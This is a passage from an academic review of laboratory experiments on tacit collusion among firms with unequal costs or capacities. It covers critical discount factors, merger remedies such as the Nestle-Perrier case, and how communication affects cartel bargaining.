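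|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 20 | 67% | 0.70 |
| 45 | 5 | 33% | 0.55 |

A firm with a large cost advantage needs to be fairly sure of the sale before it risks the higher price, while a firm with a small advantage loses little if it misses the sale. Prices can therefore rise above the static Nash level without either firm trying to collude, even between strangers who meet only once.

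The last column of the table concerns firms that meet repeatedly. With a unit cost of 10, the low-cost firm earns an average of 45 per buyer in the market if it splits the buyers with its rival at a price of 100, barely more than the 40 it can earn without its rival's cooperation. With a unit cost of 45, it earns 27.5 by sharing and 5 without cooperation. A narrower cost gap therefore also makes collusion easier, so we could not tell from higher prices alone whether mistakes or restraint had caused them. Dugar and Mitra's prediction and explanation both concern a single round, so their result is better evidence about noisy competition than about tacit collusion.

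Other experiments also found that unequal costs favour competition. *Bertrand competition with asymmetric costs* (Boone, Larrain Aylwin and colleagues, 2012) reports support for the static Nash predictions when unit costs are constant but unequal. This need not contradict Dugar and Mitra, who found prices close to the prediction when the cost gap was wide.

*Essays on pricing in experimental duopoly markets*, a Purdue University dissertation, tested price-matching guarantees, which are promises to match any lower price a competitor offers. The guarantees remove the gain from undercutting, and they raised prices significantly when firms had equal costs. When costs were unequal, participants used the guarantees less, average prices were lower, and markets moved more slowly towards the collusive price. Unequal costs had this effect even though the firms only had to settle on one price and had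 an obvious target. A low-cost firm that can profitably take the whole market gains less from a guarantee that keeps its rival in business.

This is probably the main reason for the contrast with Argenton and Müller. With rising costs, both firms produce at the static Nash prices as well as under collusion, so the low-cost firm does not have to give up half the market to get a higher price.

### Does it matter that firms set prices?

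Rivals also respond differently to restraint in quantity-setting and price-setting markets. If one firm in a Cournot market cuts its output, the other's most profitable reply is usually to produce more, so economists call quantities strategic substitutes. When firms sell somewhat different products and set prices, the most profitable reply to a higher price is a higher price, which makes prices strategic complements. A low-cost firm that keeps its price high is then more likely to see its rival do the same. Suetens and Potters found more collusion in price-setting experiments in general, but that tendency would raise collusion between firms with equal costs as well as unequal ones, so it does not explain why unequal costs reduce collusion in one kind of market and not in the other.

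Strategic complements are not enough to produce collusion between unequal firms either. *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019) reports an experiment in which two firms sold different but competing products at unit costs of 2 and 8. A firm that charged p while its rival charged r sold 20 − p + r/2 units. The static Nash prices are about 15.5 for the low-cost firm and 17.9 for the high-cost firm, while joint profit is highest at 21 and 24. In control sessions where firms chose prices at the same time, fixed pairs charged 16.0 and 17.9 on average. Participants who met a new partner each round charged almost the same, so repeated contact did not noticeably raise prices. Peeters and Strobel, in *Pricing behavior in asymmetric markets with differentiated products*, likewise found that static Nash equilibrium predicted prices well. In Fonseca and Normann's Bertrand-Edgeworth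 markets, where firms also set prices, unequal capacities lowered those prices.

Newer evidence makes it look more certain that unequal costs reduce collusion when sellers set quantities. In *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash* (2024), Argenton, Ivanova-Stenzel and Müller ran Cournot duopolies with fixed pairs and many repetitions. Equal pairs who knew each other's costs colluded partially, but with even a slight cost difference, average outputs were close to static Nash. A slight difference hardly changes what either firm gains by cheating, so critical discount factors cannot easily explain a sudden loss of collusion. The loss is what we would expect if equal firms collude by settling on an obvious equal split and any inequality disrupts this. Two of the researchers also ran the 2012 price-setting experiment, so the different results are unlikely to come from differences in how research teams generally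 run experiments.

### Does the cheaper firm lead prices up?

Unequal costs might also help by making clear which firm should move first. In the main treatment of the 2019 experiment, each firm could set its price early or wait and see whether the other had done so. Both firms do better if one leads than if they choose at the same time, and theory favours the low-cost firm as leader. In fixed pairs, the low-cost firm led in 44% of rounds and the high-cost firm in only 5%, while both waited in 43%. The low-cost firm thus emerged as leader more clearly than in the Cournot version by Fonseca, Huck and Normann.

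Yet leadership did little to raise prices. When both firms in a fixed pair waited, they charged 17.7 and 19.2 on average, because some pairs colluded. Low-cost leaders charged 17.5, and the high-cost firms that followed charged 18.0. With only six fixed pairs in each treatment, one or two pairs could have shifted these averages considerably. The low-cost firm also had little incentive to lead, since in the underlying model leading raises its profit by less than half a percent and the follower's by about 5%.

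Dijkstra (2015), in *Price Leadership and Unequal Market Sharing*, studied price leadership between firms that sell the same product but have unequal market shares. Pairs colluded more when the shares were equal. Unequal pairs colluded more when the larger firm was the follower. A follower can undercut a price it has already seen, but a large follower gains less by doing so because it already serves most of the buyers. The smaller firm may therefore be the better leader, and a firm with lower costs is not necessarily the right one to lead.

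A standard Bertrand market like Argenton and Müller's has no separate stage for leading, so a firm can lead only by raising its price in one period and hoping that the other follows in the next. Leadership is therefore a less convincing explanation of their result than the narrower range of static Nash prices and the fact that both firms keep producing.

Later work also gives their result little direct support. Orland names only two experiments on price competition with rising costs, theirs and the one by Abbink and Brandts, in which all firms were identical. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, particularly in experiments like these, where 40 periods of play by one pair count as a single independent observation. The finding is a good reason to doubt that unequal costs always hinder collusion, but not yet to think that they help.

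## What happens when firms differ in capacity?

Firms with unequal capacities can settle on a collusive price more easily than firms with unequal costs. In a Bertrand-Edgeworth market where every buyer will pay up to 100, every firm earns the most when all charge 100, and the buyers can then split between them in proportion to capacity. If unequal firms failed to collude only because they had no obvious target, unequal capacities should hinder collusion little. Theorists nevertheless expect them to hinder it, because small firms cannot punish a large one effectively. In the main experiment, prices were lower when capacities were unequal, but it is doubtful that weak punishment was the cause.

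### Why a large firm is hard to punish

In *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003) worked out how patient firms must be to sustain collusion when they set prices and have limited capacity. Fonseca and Normann simplified the model for the laboratory. In one of their markets, a large firm that can supply 268 units and a small firm that can supply 134 sell to 300 buyers. Neither firm has production costs.

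If both firms charge 100, the large firm serves 200 buyers, because it owns two-thirds of the total capacity, and earns 20,000. By charging slightly less, it sells all 268 units and earns almost 26,800. The small firm can respond with low prices in every later period, but it can serve only 134 buyers. The other 166 have to buy from the large firm, which can charge them 100 and earn 16,600. This is also the large firm's profit in the static Nash equilibrium, so its critical discount factor is

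(26,800 − 20,000) / (26,800 − 16,600) = 6,800 / 10,200 = 0.67.

If the two firms had 201 units each, each would earn 15,000 by colluding, 20,100 by cheating and 9,900 under punishment. The critical discount factor would be 5,100/10,200, or 0.50.

In all such markets, the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total capacity, as long as its rivals together cannot serve every buyer. Let k be the largest firm's capacity, K the total capacity and M the number of buyers. At a price of 100, the largest firm sells kM/K units while it colludes, k units when it cheats, and M − (K − k) units under punishment. The gain from cheating is then proportional to k(K − M)/K, and the gap between cheating and punishment is proportional to K − M. The critical discount factor is the first divided by the second, or k/K.

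| Capacities | Largest firm's gain from cheating | Its loss in each later period | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134-134-134 | 3,400 | 6,800 | 0.33 |
| 160-134-108 | 4,060 | 6,140 | 0.40 |
| 201-201 | 5,100 | 5,100 | 0.50 |
| 268-134 | 6,800 | 3,400 | 0.67 |

As the largest firm grows, it gains more by cheating and loses less afterwards. With total capacity fixed, the number of firms matters only through the size of the largest, so three equal firms should find collusion easier than two. (Fonseca and Normann's formal proposition states that a larger leading firm "reduces" the critical discount factor. This must be a slip, since their own formula shows an increase.)

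However, the small firm can be as hard to keep in the agreement as the large one. In the 268-134 market, the small firm earns 10,000 by colluding, 13,400 by cheating and 8,300 at static Nash, so its critical discount factor is also 0.67. The large firm could in principle punish it harder, by charging so little that the small firm earned only 3,200 from the 32 buyers whom the large firm cannot serve. This would lower the small firm's critical discount factor to 0.33. But the large firm would have to keep its own price below 24, and Compte and colleagues note that a large firm may be reluctant to take part in such a punishment. No punishment can push the large firm's profit below 16,600. As with unequal costs, which firm is harder to keep in the agreement depends on how the firms respond to cheating.

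### The opposite prediction for a single round

If firms consider only the current period, prices are higher when the leading firm is larger. The price floor is about 49 in the 201-201 market and about 62 in the 268-134 market, because the large firm can always sell to 166 buyers. The small firm can charge almost 62 without risk of losing sales, so it has no reason to go much lower. With three firms of 134 units, the floor is only about 24.

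Average static Nash prices rise in the same order, from 32 with three equal firms to 66 with two equal firms and 83 in the 268-134 market, so the two theories rank these markets in opposite ways.

### The experiment

Fonseca and Normann ran all four markets from the table at Royal Holloway, near London, in 2004 and 2005. All four had the same demand and a total capacity of 402 units. This let them compare equal and unequal firms in markets with the same number of firms, and compare two firms with three while allowing for inequality.

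There were six markets of each kind, with 60 participants in all. Each participant kept the same capacity and the same rivals throughout, knew everyone's capacity, and saw all prices after every period. Play lasted at least 30 periods, and from then on had a 5/6 chance of continuing after each period. The results below leave out the first ten periods, when participants were still learning. Concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from capacities.

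| Capacities | Concentration | Static Nash price | Average price | Degree of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134-134-134 | 3,333 | 32.0 | 64.69 | 0.48 |
| 160-134-108 | 3,417 | 47.9 | 43.56 | −0.08 |
| 201-201 | 5,000 | 66.0 | 78.44 | 0.37 |
| 268-134 | 5,556 | 83.0 | 73.39 | −0.57 |

(The static Nash price for 160-134-108 is the one that Fonseca and Normann report. Their formula gives 48.6, but the difference hardly matters.)

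For a given number of firms, the market with unequal capacities was more concentrated but had a lower price. Fonseca and Normann estimated that having two firms instead of three raised prices by 20.4 (standard error 4.8) and that unequal capacities lowered them by 12.2 (standard error 4.7). Both effects are unlikely to be due to chance. Static Nash equilibrium correctly predicts only the effect of the number of firms, and the collusion model correctly predicts only the effect of inequality.

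The estimate of 12.2 averages two quite different effects. Unequal capacities lowered prices by about 18 in markets with three firms but by only about 6 in markets with two, where the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Capacities were more unequal in the two-firm markets, where the large firm was twice the size of its rival. The critical discount factor also rises more in those markets, from 0.50 to 0.67, compared with 0.33 to 0.40 in the three-firm markets. Neither theory explains why the milder inequality had the larger effect, though with six markets of each kind it could be chance.

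### Two mergers with the same result

A merger of two firms turns the 134-134-134 market into the 268-134 market. The estimates imply that losing a competitor raises the price by 20.4 and the new inequality lowers it by 12.2, for a net rise of about 8. In a direct comparison, prices were 7.3 higher in the merged market, with a standard error of 6.9, which is not a significant difference. But the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 7 to a rise of 21, so these results do not show that the merger would be harmless.

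A merger between the largest and smallest firms in the 160-134-108 market also produces the 268-134 market. The average price was about 30 higher in the merged market than in the original one, probably because the original firms were already unequal. This merger also removes a competitor, but it reduces equality much less. An authority that looked only at the market after the merger would miss this difference.

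No firms actually merged in this experiment. Fonseca and Normann compared separate groups of participants, none of whom had experienced another market structure. They also assumed that merging brings no cost savings. (An earlier experiment by Davis and Holt had moved capacity between sellers too, but the sellers with market power in it all had the same costs and capacity.)

### Were the firms colluding?

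The first 30 periods were certain to take place, and after that the chance of continuing was 0.83, well above the highest critical discount factor of 0.67. Full collusion was therefore possible in all four markets, and strictly speaking the theory is no basis for expecting different amounts of it. Fonseca and Normann used critical discount factors only to rank the markets, assuming that collusion becomes rarer as the conditions for it become more demanding. They accept that this is a rough reading of the theory.

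Prices in the equal markets were well above static Nash, but the firms did not behave as if they had settled on a common price. All firms charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never twice in a row. That price was 100 in only two of the 12 cases. If collusion had been building up gradually, high prices should also have tended to follow high prices. They did to some extent with three equal firms, where the correlation between consecutive periods' prices was 0.64, but hardly at all with two, where it was 0.17.

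Simple undercutting can explain these high averages at least as well. Suppose each firm expects its rivals to repeat their last price, and charges slightly less. Prices fall step by step until a firm would earn more by charging 100 to the buyers its rivals cannot serve. That firm raises its price to 100, and the undercutting starts again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. The average price over a full cycle is halfway between the lowest price and 100, which can be far above the static Nash level even though no firm is colluding.

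Fonseca and Normann (2013), in *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, compared this prediction with their earlier data from the equal markets and with new sessions. The cycle would give average prices of 75.6 with two firms of 201 units and 61.9 with three firms of 134, close to the observed 78.4 and 64.7. Static Nash prices, recalculated because participants could choose only whole numbers, were 69.1 and 37.0. The new sessions also used equal firms but varied their spare capacity. With two firms, average prices fell from 85 when each could supply 175 units to 54 when each could supply 250. The critical discount factor is 0.50 in both cases, so it cannot explain the fall, but the cycle and static Nash equilibrium both predict lower prices with more spare capacity.

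If the equal firms were not colluding, inequality cannot have lowered prices by preventing collusion. Undercutting cycles also do not explain prices in the unequal markets. The same calculation gives average prices of about 81 for the 268-134 market and 68 for the 160-134-108 market, but the observed prices were 73 and 44. The observed prices are also below the static Nash level, to which firms should return when collusion fails. Together, the firms in the 268-134 market earned about 22,000 per period, compared with 24,900 at static Nash.

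Many individual prices in the unequal markets were also too low to make sense in a single round. In the 268-134 market, 90 of 516 prices were below the floor of 62, and in the 160-134-108 market, more than a third of prices were outside the range that static theory allows. In the equal markets, only 6 of 660 prices were below the floor.

The large firm in the 268-134 market departed furthest from the static prediction. It was predicted to charge 100 half the time, since 166 buyers had to buy from it anyway, and this would have allowed the small firm to charge more as well. It charged 100 only 11% of the time, and its median price was 74. The small firm's median was 70, not much below the predicted 76.5. In the 160-134-108 market, the medians were 49 for the large firm and 50 for each of the others, and the three firms' prices did not differ significantly. Participants thus seem to have competed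 in much the same way whatever their firm's size. When a large firm prices like a small one, the market becomes more competitive than predicted, even if no collusive arrangement has broken down.

Participants in the 268-134 market also had less money to gain from colluding. Fonseca and Normann converted profits into pounds at a different rate in each two-firm market. Over 30 periods, full collusion would have earned each firm in the 201-201 market £4.37 more than static Nash, while in the 268-134 market it would have earned the large firm only £2.27 more and the small firm £1.13 more. This might explain part of the price difference between the two-firm markets, but it cannot explain the larger difference between the three-firm markets, where full collusion was worth £13.60 to each of the equal firms and still £8 to £12 to the unequal ones.

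So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that unequal capacities lowered prices, but only weak evidence that they did so by hindering collusion.

### Can a merger remedy backfire?

Competition authorities sometimes allow a merger on condition that the merged firm sells part of its capacity to a rival. Fonseca and Normann conclude that such remedies can backfire when they are designed to make firms equal. In the 268-134 market, transferring 67 units would create two equal firms, reducing concentration from 5,556 to 5,000 and the static Nash price from 83 to 66. But in the experiment, the average price was about 5 higher with two equal firms than in the 268-134 market. The price with two equal firms was also significantly higher than with three equal firms, while the price in the 268-134 market was not.

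Compte and colleagues had made the same argument about a real case. In 1992, Nestlé bid for Perrier, its larger rival in the French bottled water market, and agreed to pass Perrier's Volvic brand to BSN, the third large producer. The European Commission was concerned that this would leave two similar firms that could easily collude. It approved the deal only after Nestlé promised to sell several brands and three billion litres of capacity to another company.

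Compte and colleagues needed a more general version of the formula to analyse the case, because some of the firms could supply the entire market alone. When the largest firm's rivals can together serve every buyer, it has no captive buyers to protect it, and they can punish it by driving its profit to zero. The critical discount factor is then 1 − M/K, where K counts each firm's capacity only up to the size of the market, since no firm can sell more than that.

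In such markets, inequality can even make collusion easier. With 300 buyers and three firms of 250 units each, the critical discount factor is 1 − 300/750, or 0.60. If the same capacity is split into 450, 150 and 150, the two small firms together can still serve all 300 buyers, but the large firm has 150 more units than there are buyers and cannot use them to take customers. The critical discount factor falls to 1 − 300/600, or 0.50.

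Compte and colleagues estimated the producers' capacities from hints in the Commission's decision. The last column of the table applies their static model to the same estimates. It shows how far above cost the average price would be without collusion, as a percentage of a monopolist's margin.

| | Capacity as a share of the market | Critical discount factor | Margin without collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
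| Before the merger | Perrier over 1, Nestlé 0.34, BSN 0.34 | 0.59 | 54% |
| Merger, Nestlé keeps Volvic | Nestlé over 1, BSN 0.34 | 0.75 | 88% |
| Merger, BSN gets Volvic | Nestlé over 1, BSN over 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| The Commission's solution | Nestlé over 1, BSN over 1, new firm 0.57 | 0.61 | 0% |

The transfer of Volvic would have made collusion easier than in any of the other situations. Compte and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why the companies wanted the transfer. They argue that collusion would have been hardest if Nestlé had kept Volvic, and that this would have been better for competition than the Commission's solution.

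The last column shows the weakness of this argument. If Nestlé had kept Volvic, BSN could have served only about a third of the market, and Nestlé could have charged the remaining buyers a high price without BSN's cooperation. A remedy that creates equal firms backfires only if the firms then collude and the collusion does more harm than the unilateral effect the remedy prevents. Compte and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collusion matters little when the small firms have very little capacity, because profits are close to the monopoly level even without it.

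Collusion between equal firms may not last either. In Olczak's *Unilateral versus Coordinated Effects*, uncertain demand makes it hard for firms to tell whether a rival has cheated, so they sometimes start price wars by mistake. Consumers may then be better off with collusion that often breaks down than with the alternative. The experiment also only weakly supports the warning about remedies, since the price difference between the two-firm markets had a p-value of 0.085 and may not have come from collusion.

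### When size means something other than capacity

*Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2005) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion for firms that differ in their shares of a cost-reducing asset rather than in capacity. The firms set quantities, and a merger that makes their shares more unequal hinders collusion. As in the capacity model, the firms do not disagree about which price to charge, unlike the low-cost and high-cost firms in Mason and colleagues' Cournot market.

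*The Coordinated Effects of Mergers in Differentiated Products Markets* (Kühn, 2004) measures a firm's size by the number of brands it owns. The smallest firm is the most tempted to undercut because it can win customers from many rival brands, while a firm that owns most of the market would largely be taking customers from itself. The largest firm also makes collusion harder to sustain, because it suffers most in a price war and so has the least incentive to punish a firm that cheats.

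In a numerical example that Kühn uses, each brand costs 40 per unit to make and the monopoly price is 70. Profits are scaled so that each brand earns 900 when all brands charge 70. A firm that owns a fifth of the brands can then gain 80 per brand by undercutting, but a firm that owns four-fifths can gain only 7.5. If all prices fall to cost as a punishment, the small firm could earn 500 per brand by raising its own prices again, and the large firm could earn 750. The large firm therefore has more reason to end the price war early.

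This reverses the roles in the capacity model, where the large firm gains the most by cheating and the small firm lacks the means to punish it. But the implications for mergers are similar. Kühn found that the highest price the firms can sustain falls when the largest firm takes over any firm except the smallest. It rises when the smallest firm merges with any firm except the largest, because the merger gives the firm most tempted to undercut less reason to do so.

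These results assume that all firms charge the same price, both while colluding and during punishment. When Kühn let two firms charge different prices and calculated the best arrangement numerically, the smaller firm charged less than the larger one, which gave it less reason to cheat. With moderate inequality, the larger firm charged more than the monopoly price. The average price fell slightly at first, then rose above the monopoly price as the firms became more unequal. The firms' average profit fell over a wide range of inequality. Inequality may therefore make collusion less profitable without lowering the prices buyers pay.

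Garrod and Olczak describe a clear consensus in recent theory that collusion is harder when firms differ in capacity or in the number of products they sell. Markets with plenty of spare capacity are one exception. Madio finds another in *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm*, which studies markets where firms choose quantities and only one of them has limited capacity. That firm has little incentive to cheat, and collusion does not become steadily easier or harder as it grows.

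### Other experiments with unequal capacities

A later experiment, Mago and Dechenaux's *Price leadership and firm size asymmetry* (2009), found the opposite of Fonseca and Normann's result. In its markets with two price-setting firms of unequal capacity, prices were higher when the difference in size was large. The main difference in design was that each firm could either announce its price early or wait. In theory the large firm should lead, and it often did, though firms also often chose at the same time. Both firms tended to wait when the difference in size was small, and both often announced early when it was large. Prices were higher when one firm led, whether it was the large firm or the small one.

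The 268-134 market helps explain why timing could reverse the effect of inequality. If the large firm announces a price of 100 first, the small firm does best by charging 99. The large firm then earns 16,600, the same as at static Nash, and the small firm earns nearly 13,300 instead of 8,300. Every buyer pays 99 or 100, although each firm is only doing what is best for itself in that round. When firms choose simultaneously, the large firm cannot show that it is leaving part of the market to its rival, and the large firms in Fonseca and Normann's experiment rarely did leave it. The higher prices that Mago and Dechenaux found may thus be a unilateral effect, which would not contradict the theory that inequality hinders collusion.

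A small firm may also gain from limiting its own capacity. Cracau and Sadrieh (2013), in *Coexistence of small and dominant firms in Bertrand competition*, let a small firm choose a price and a capacity of up to 50 units before a dominant firm with no capacity limit set its own price. Buyers wanted 100 − p units at price p, and neither firm had production costs. In theory, the small firm should offer 30 units at 14. The dominant firm could match that price and earn 1,204 from the whole market, but it earns slightly more, 1,225, by charging 35 to the remaining buyers. If the small firm offered 50 units at 14, the dominant firm could earn only 625 from the remaining buyers, so it would match the price and leave the small firm with nothing.

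Seven pairs of participants played this game for 20 rounds. The small firms offered about 30 units on average, as predicted, but charged significantly more than 14. The dominant firms left them their customers in less than half of cases in the first two rounds, but in all cases by the end. This was partly restraint, because the dominant firm could sometimes have earned more by taking those customers. If the small firm offers 30 units at 20, for instance, the dominant firm earns 1,600 by matching that price but only 1,225 by leaving the small firm its customers. Cracau and Sadrieh interpret such behaviour as tacit collusion, since both firms often earned more than in equilibrium.

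The dominant firms seem to have tolerated the small firm only as long as it stayed small. In another treatment, the small firm also had lower costs. In theory, this should have let it sell more and nearly double its profit, but it earned less than small firms without the cost advantage because dominant firms reacted aggressively when it offered a large quantity.

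## Can unequal firms collude once they can talk, and which of them join?

In almost all the experiments described so far, participants could show their intentions only through the prices and quantities they chose. If unequal firms fail to collude mainly because they cannot agree on a division, they should do much better once they can talk. In experiments with two firms, talking helped, but it tended to shift profit from the low-cost firm to the high-cost one. In markets with more firms, some firms preferred to stay out of the cartel and undercut it.

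### Announcing a price is not enough

Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, compared markets with no communication, with price announcements and with written chat. In the announcement markets, each seller could announce a price before every period but did not have to charge it. In the chat markets, sellers could write to each other for 60 seconds before every period about anything except their names and payments outside the laboratory.

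Buyers wanted 150 − p units at a price of p. Each seller chose a price and a limit on how many units it would sell, so it could leave some buyers to its rival. A seller's first few units cost 10 each and further units cost 54 each. Sellers in equal pairs could each produce 12 units at the lower cost, while in unequal pairs one seller could produce 18 and the other 6. The static Nash price was 54 or 55 in every market, and a price of 102 maximized joint profit.

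This design separates the problem of dividing the gains from the incentive to cheat. As long as both sellers use up their cheap units, the low-cost seller's advantage is a fixed bonus of 12 × 44 = 528 per period, which doesn't change the seller's best price or the gain from undercutting. If both charge 102 and sell 24 units each, the low-cost seller earns 1,944 and the high-cost seller earns 1,416. Either can gain 1,151 by charging 101 for one period, but then loses 1,152 in every later period if the price falls to 54. The critical discount factor is therefore 0.50 for both, the same as for equal sellers.

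The participants were 242 students at Chapman University in California. Each market ran for at least 40 periods and then had an 80% chance of continuing after each period. The average prices below are for periods 21 to 40, after participants had time to learn.

| | No communication | Announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal sellers | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two unequal sellers | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
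| Three equal sellers | 56.3 | 57.7 | – |
| Four equal sellers | – | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Announcements raised average prices in both kinds of pair, but the average can rise without collusion if one seller repeatedly raises its price and the other does not follow. Harrington and colleagues therefore also counted the periods, out of 20, in which both sellers charged the same price above 55.

| | No communication | Announcements | Chat |
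|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal sellers | 3.5 | 9.0 | 18.3 |
| Two unequal sellers | 1.8 | 2.9 | 11.0 |

With announcements, five of the 12 equal pairs settled on identical high prices, and another five stayed near the competitive price apart from some failed attempts to raise it. Unequal pairs charged more than they did without announcements, but the two firms in a pair hardly ever charged the same price. Their profits were not both high and stable.

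A working paper of the same title (Harrington and colleagues, 2013) describes one unequal pair that did find an arrangement late in its session. The high-cost seller kept announcing 100. The low-cost seller began announcing 57, charged that price, and sold only its 18 cheap units, so its rival could sell to the remaining buyers at a slightly higher price. Over about ten periods, the low-cost seller raised its price to 99 and the high-cost seller followed to 100. The low-cost seller then earned 1,602 and the high-cost seller earned 1,736.

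The evidence that equal and unequal pairs differ is fairly weak. With announcements, equal pairs charged matching prices significantly more often than unequal pairs did (p = 0.048), but their average prices were not significantly higher. The increase in matching prices among equal pairs, from 3.5 periods to 9.0, could also be due to chance (p = 0.17). The evidence that announcements achieved little with three or four sellers is stronger. A seller with one rival has to convince only that rival that it will charge a high price, but when there are two rivals, each must also believe that the other is convinced.

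The unequal pairs did not charge 102 and split the buyers, although both sellers would have earned more than twice their static Nash profit by doing so. Harrington and colleagues suggest that charging the same price was no longer the obvious choice because it left the sellers with different profits. To divide the profits another way, the sellers would have had to coordinate quantities too, but they could announce only prices. On this view, unequal firms need to agree on both the best price and a division of profits that each finds natural.

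By the same explanation, announcements should be of little use to real firms, which are rarely equal. Yet American airlines seem to have used them successfully to coordinate fares. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy between their results and actual markets.

### What unequal pairs agreed on

Chat brought prices close to the monopoly level in both equal and unequal pairs. Compared with announcements, it raised the price by about 19 in equal pairs and about 29 in unequal pairs, which had started from a lower price. Eleven of the 12 equal pairs and ten of the 12 unequal pairs eventually colluded.

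Seven of those ten unequal pairs charged identical prices near 102. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard theory of how two parties divide a gain, predicts that such pairs would sell equal amounts, which gives both sellers the same gain over static Nash. Three of the seven pairs did so. In the other four, the high-cost seller sold more than half. Two pairs came very close to equal profits of 1,680 each, which required the high-cost seller to make about 61% of the sales.

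The other three pairs had more unusual arrangements. In one, the sellers took turns as monopolist at 102. In another, they took turns selling at about 145, a price so high that together they earned less than if they had competed. The third pair charged 90 and 82, and the high-cost seller limited itself to 42 units, so that each earned exactly 1,440. They did this for the last 21 periods of their session.

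The low-cost participant in the third pair proposed equal profits. Harrington and colleagues also quote a low-cost participant in another pair who kept working out combinations that gave both sellers the same profit. In a third conversation, the high-cost participant proposed a division that meant "a little less for you and a little more for me", and the low-cost participant agreed. These are only three conversations, but they suggest that equal profits were not just a demand by the high-cost seller.

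Equal profits would also cost the low-cost seller fairly little in this market. With equal profits it would earn 1,680, more than twice the 792 it earned at a price of 54. The need to keep high-cost sellers from cheating can explain very little of the share they got. If a seller that cheats must sell nothing for one period before collusion resumes, the low-cost seller has more to lose, because it forgoes the profit on more low-cost units. At a price of 102, it would need 40.3% of sales to keep to the agreement and the high-cost seller would need 50.4%, but some high-cost sellers got about 60%.

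Chat probably helped unequal pairs because it let them name exact prices and quantities. In a later experiment, Andres used machine learning to analyse participants' messages and found that communication raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave.

### Dividing a small gain

When firms choose quantities and one has lower costs throughout, there is less to gain from colluding, and the low-cost firm loses much more from equality. Fischer and Normann studied such a market in *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*. Participants who could not communicate stayed close to the static Nash equilibrium. When participants could talk, high-cost firms gained at the expense of low-cost firms. An earlier version, in Fischer's dissertation *Essays on Repeated Strategic Interactions and the Organization of Multinational Firms*, reports that joint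 profits rose above the static Nash level but nearly all of the gain went to the high-cost firm.

Fischer and Normann compared the outcomes with several theories of bargaining. Martin and colleagues later tested such theories on algorithms that choose quantities, and they define three that place the firms at different points on the Pareto frontier. Under one, the equal split, both firms earn the same profit. Under another, equal relative gains, both raise their profits by the same percentage above what they would earn without an agreement, usually taken to be the static Nash profit.

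The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also takes into account the most that each firm could hope for, which is its profit as the only producer. Each firm gets the same fraction of the distance between its profit without an agreement and that maximum. If a firm earns d without an agreement and m as the only producer, its collusive profit π must satisfy

(π − d) / (m − d) = the same fraction for both firms.

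The table applies these rules to one market from a set that includes Fischer and Normann's. The price is 91 minus total output, and unit costs are 13 and 25. The low-cost firm would earn 1,521 if it were the only producer, and the high-cost firm would earn 1,089 if it were. The rule in the last row matters for a later treatment, although it is not a bargaining theory.

| | Output (low-cost, high-cost) | Price | Profit (low-cost, high-cost) |
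|---|---|---|---|
| Static Nash | 30.0, 18.0 | 43.0 | 900, 324 |
| Equal split | 14.7, 20.4 | 55.9 | 630, 630 |
| Equal relative gains | 24.2, 12.3 | 54.5 | 1,006, 362 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 23.0, 13.3 | 54.7 | 958, 396 |
| Equal outputs | 18.0, 18.0 | 55.0 | 756, 540 |

The three theories imply almost the same price but very different divisions of profit. Equal relative gains would give each firm about 12% more profit than at static Nash. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move each firm about 9% of the way from its static Nash profit to its monopoly profit, which favours the high-cost firm somewhat more. An equal split would nearly double the high-cost firm's profit and cut the low-cost firm's by 30%, compared with no agreement.

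None of the bargaining solutions predicted the results well, according to the published article, though Fischer makes an exception for the equal split. Equal relative gains and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can hardly be right, because both predict that the low-cost firm earns clearly more than in static Nash, and low-cost firms gained almost nothing from talking or lost by it. The equal split at least correctly predicts that the gains go to the high-cost firm.

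But it is puzzling that a low-cost firm would agree to anything close to an equal split. In every market with unequal costs in the set, an equal split gives the low-cost firm less than its static Nash profit, so a threat to return to static Nash could not keep it in the agreement, however patient it was. Low-cost participants may have cared about fairness, or may not have realised how much they could earn without an agreement. They may also have feared something worse than static Nash, such as the harsher fallback Martin and colleagues consider, in which the other firm produces as much as it can. A low-cost firm facing that threat might accept less.

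The difference between the two experiments is thus partly in how much extra profit there was to share. In the market that Harrington and colleagues used, full collusion more than tripled joint profit, from 1,056 to 3,360, so the low-cost seller could give up some of the gain and still earn more than without collusion. In the Cournot example, equal relative gains raise joint profit by only 12%, so almost any move towards equality reduces the low-cost firm's profit.

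### Earned and random advantages

In most of these experiments, participants got low costs by chance. Harrington and colleagues suggest that participants may have aimed for equal profits because nobody had earned the better position. Earlier bargaining experiments had found that people insist less on equality when one of them has earned an advantage.

Fischer and Normann tested this by having participants compete for the low-cost role in a contest. Low-cost firms then earned more than when the role was assigned at random. Fischer adds that firms often colluded by producing equal amounts. In the example, the low-cost firm earns 756 when outputs are equal, instead of the 630 it would get from an equal split of profits. It keeps the full benefit of its lower costs on each unit but doesn't get a larger share of the market.

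Even so, 756 is well below the 900 that the low-cost firm earns in the static Nash equilibrium. Equal outputs also give the low-cost firm less than its static Nash profit in the other unequal markets of the set. The contest made the division less unfavourable to the low-cost firm, but the firm would still lose by accepting such a simple division.

If the contest rewarded skill, it also gave the low-cost role to more able participants, who might have bargained better whether or not anyone thought they deserved more. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about experiments that assign costs at random. Real firms often owe their low costs to investment or experience, and are probably less willing to give up the benefit than a student who was given them by chance. A high-cost firm could still argue for equal profits as a bargaining tactic, and managers whose pay depends on outperforming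 rivals may care about relative profits.

### Why some firms stay outside

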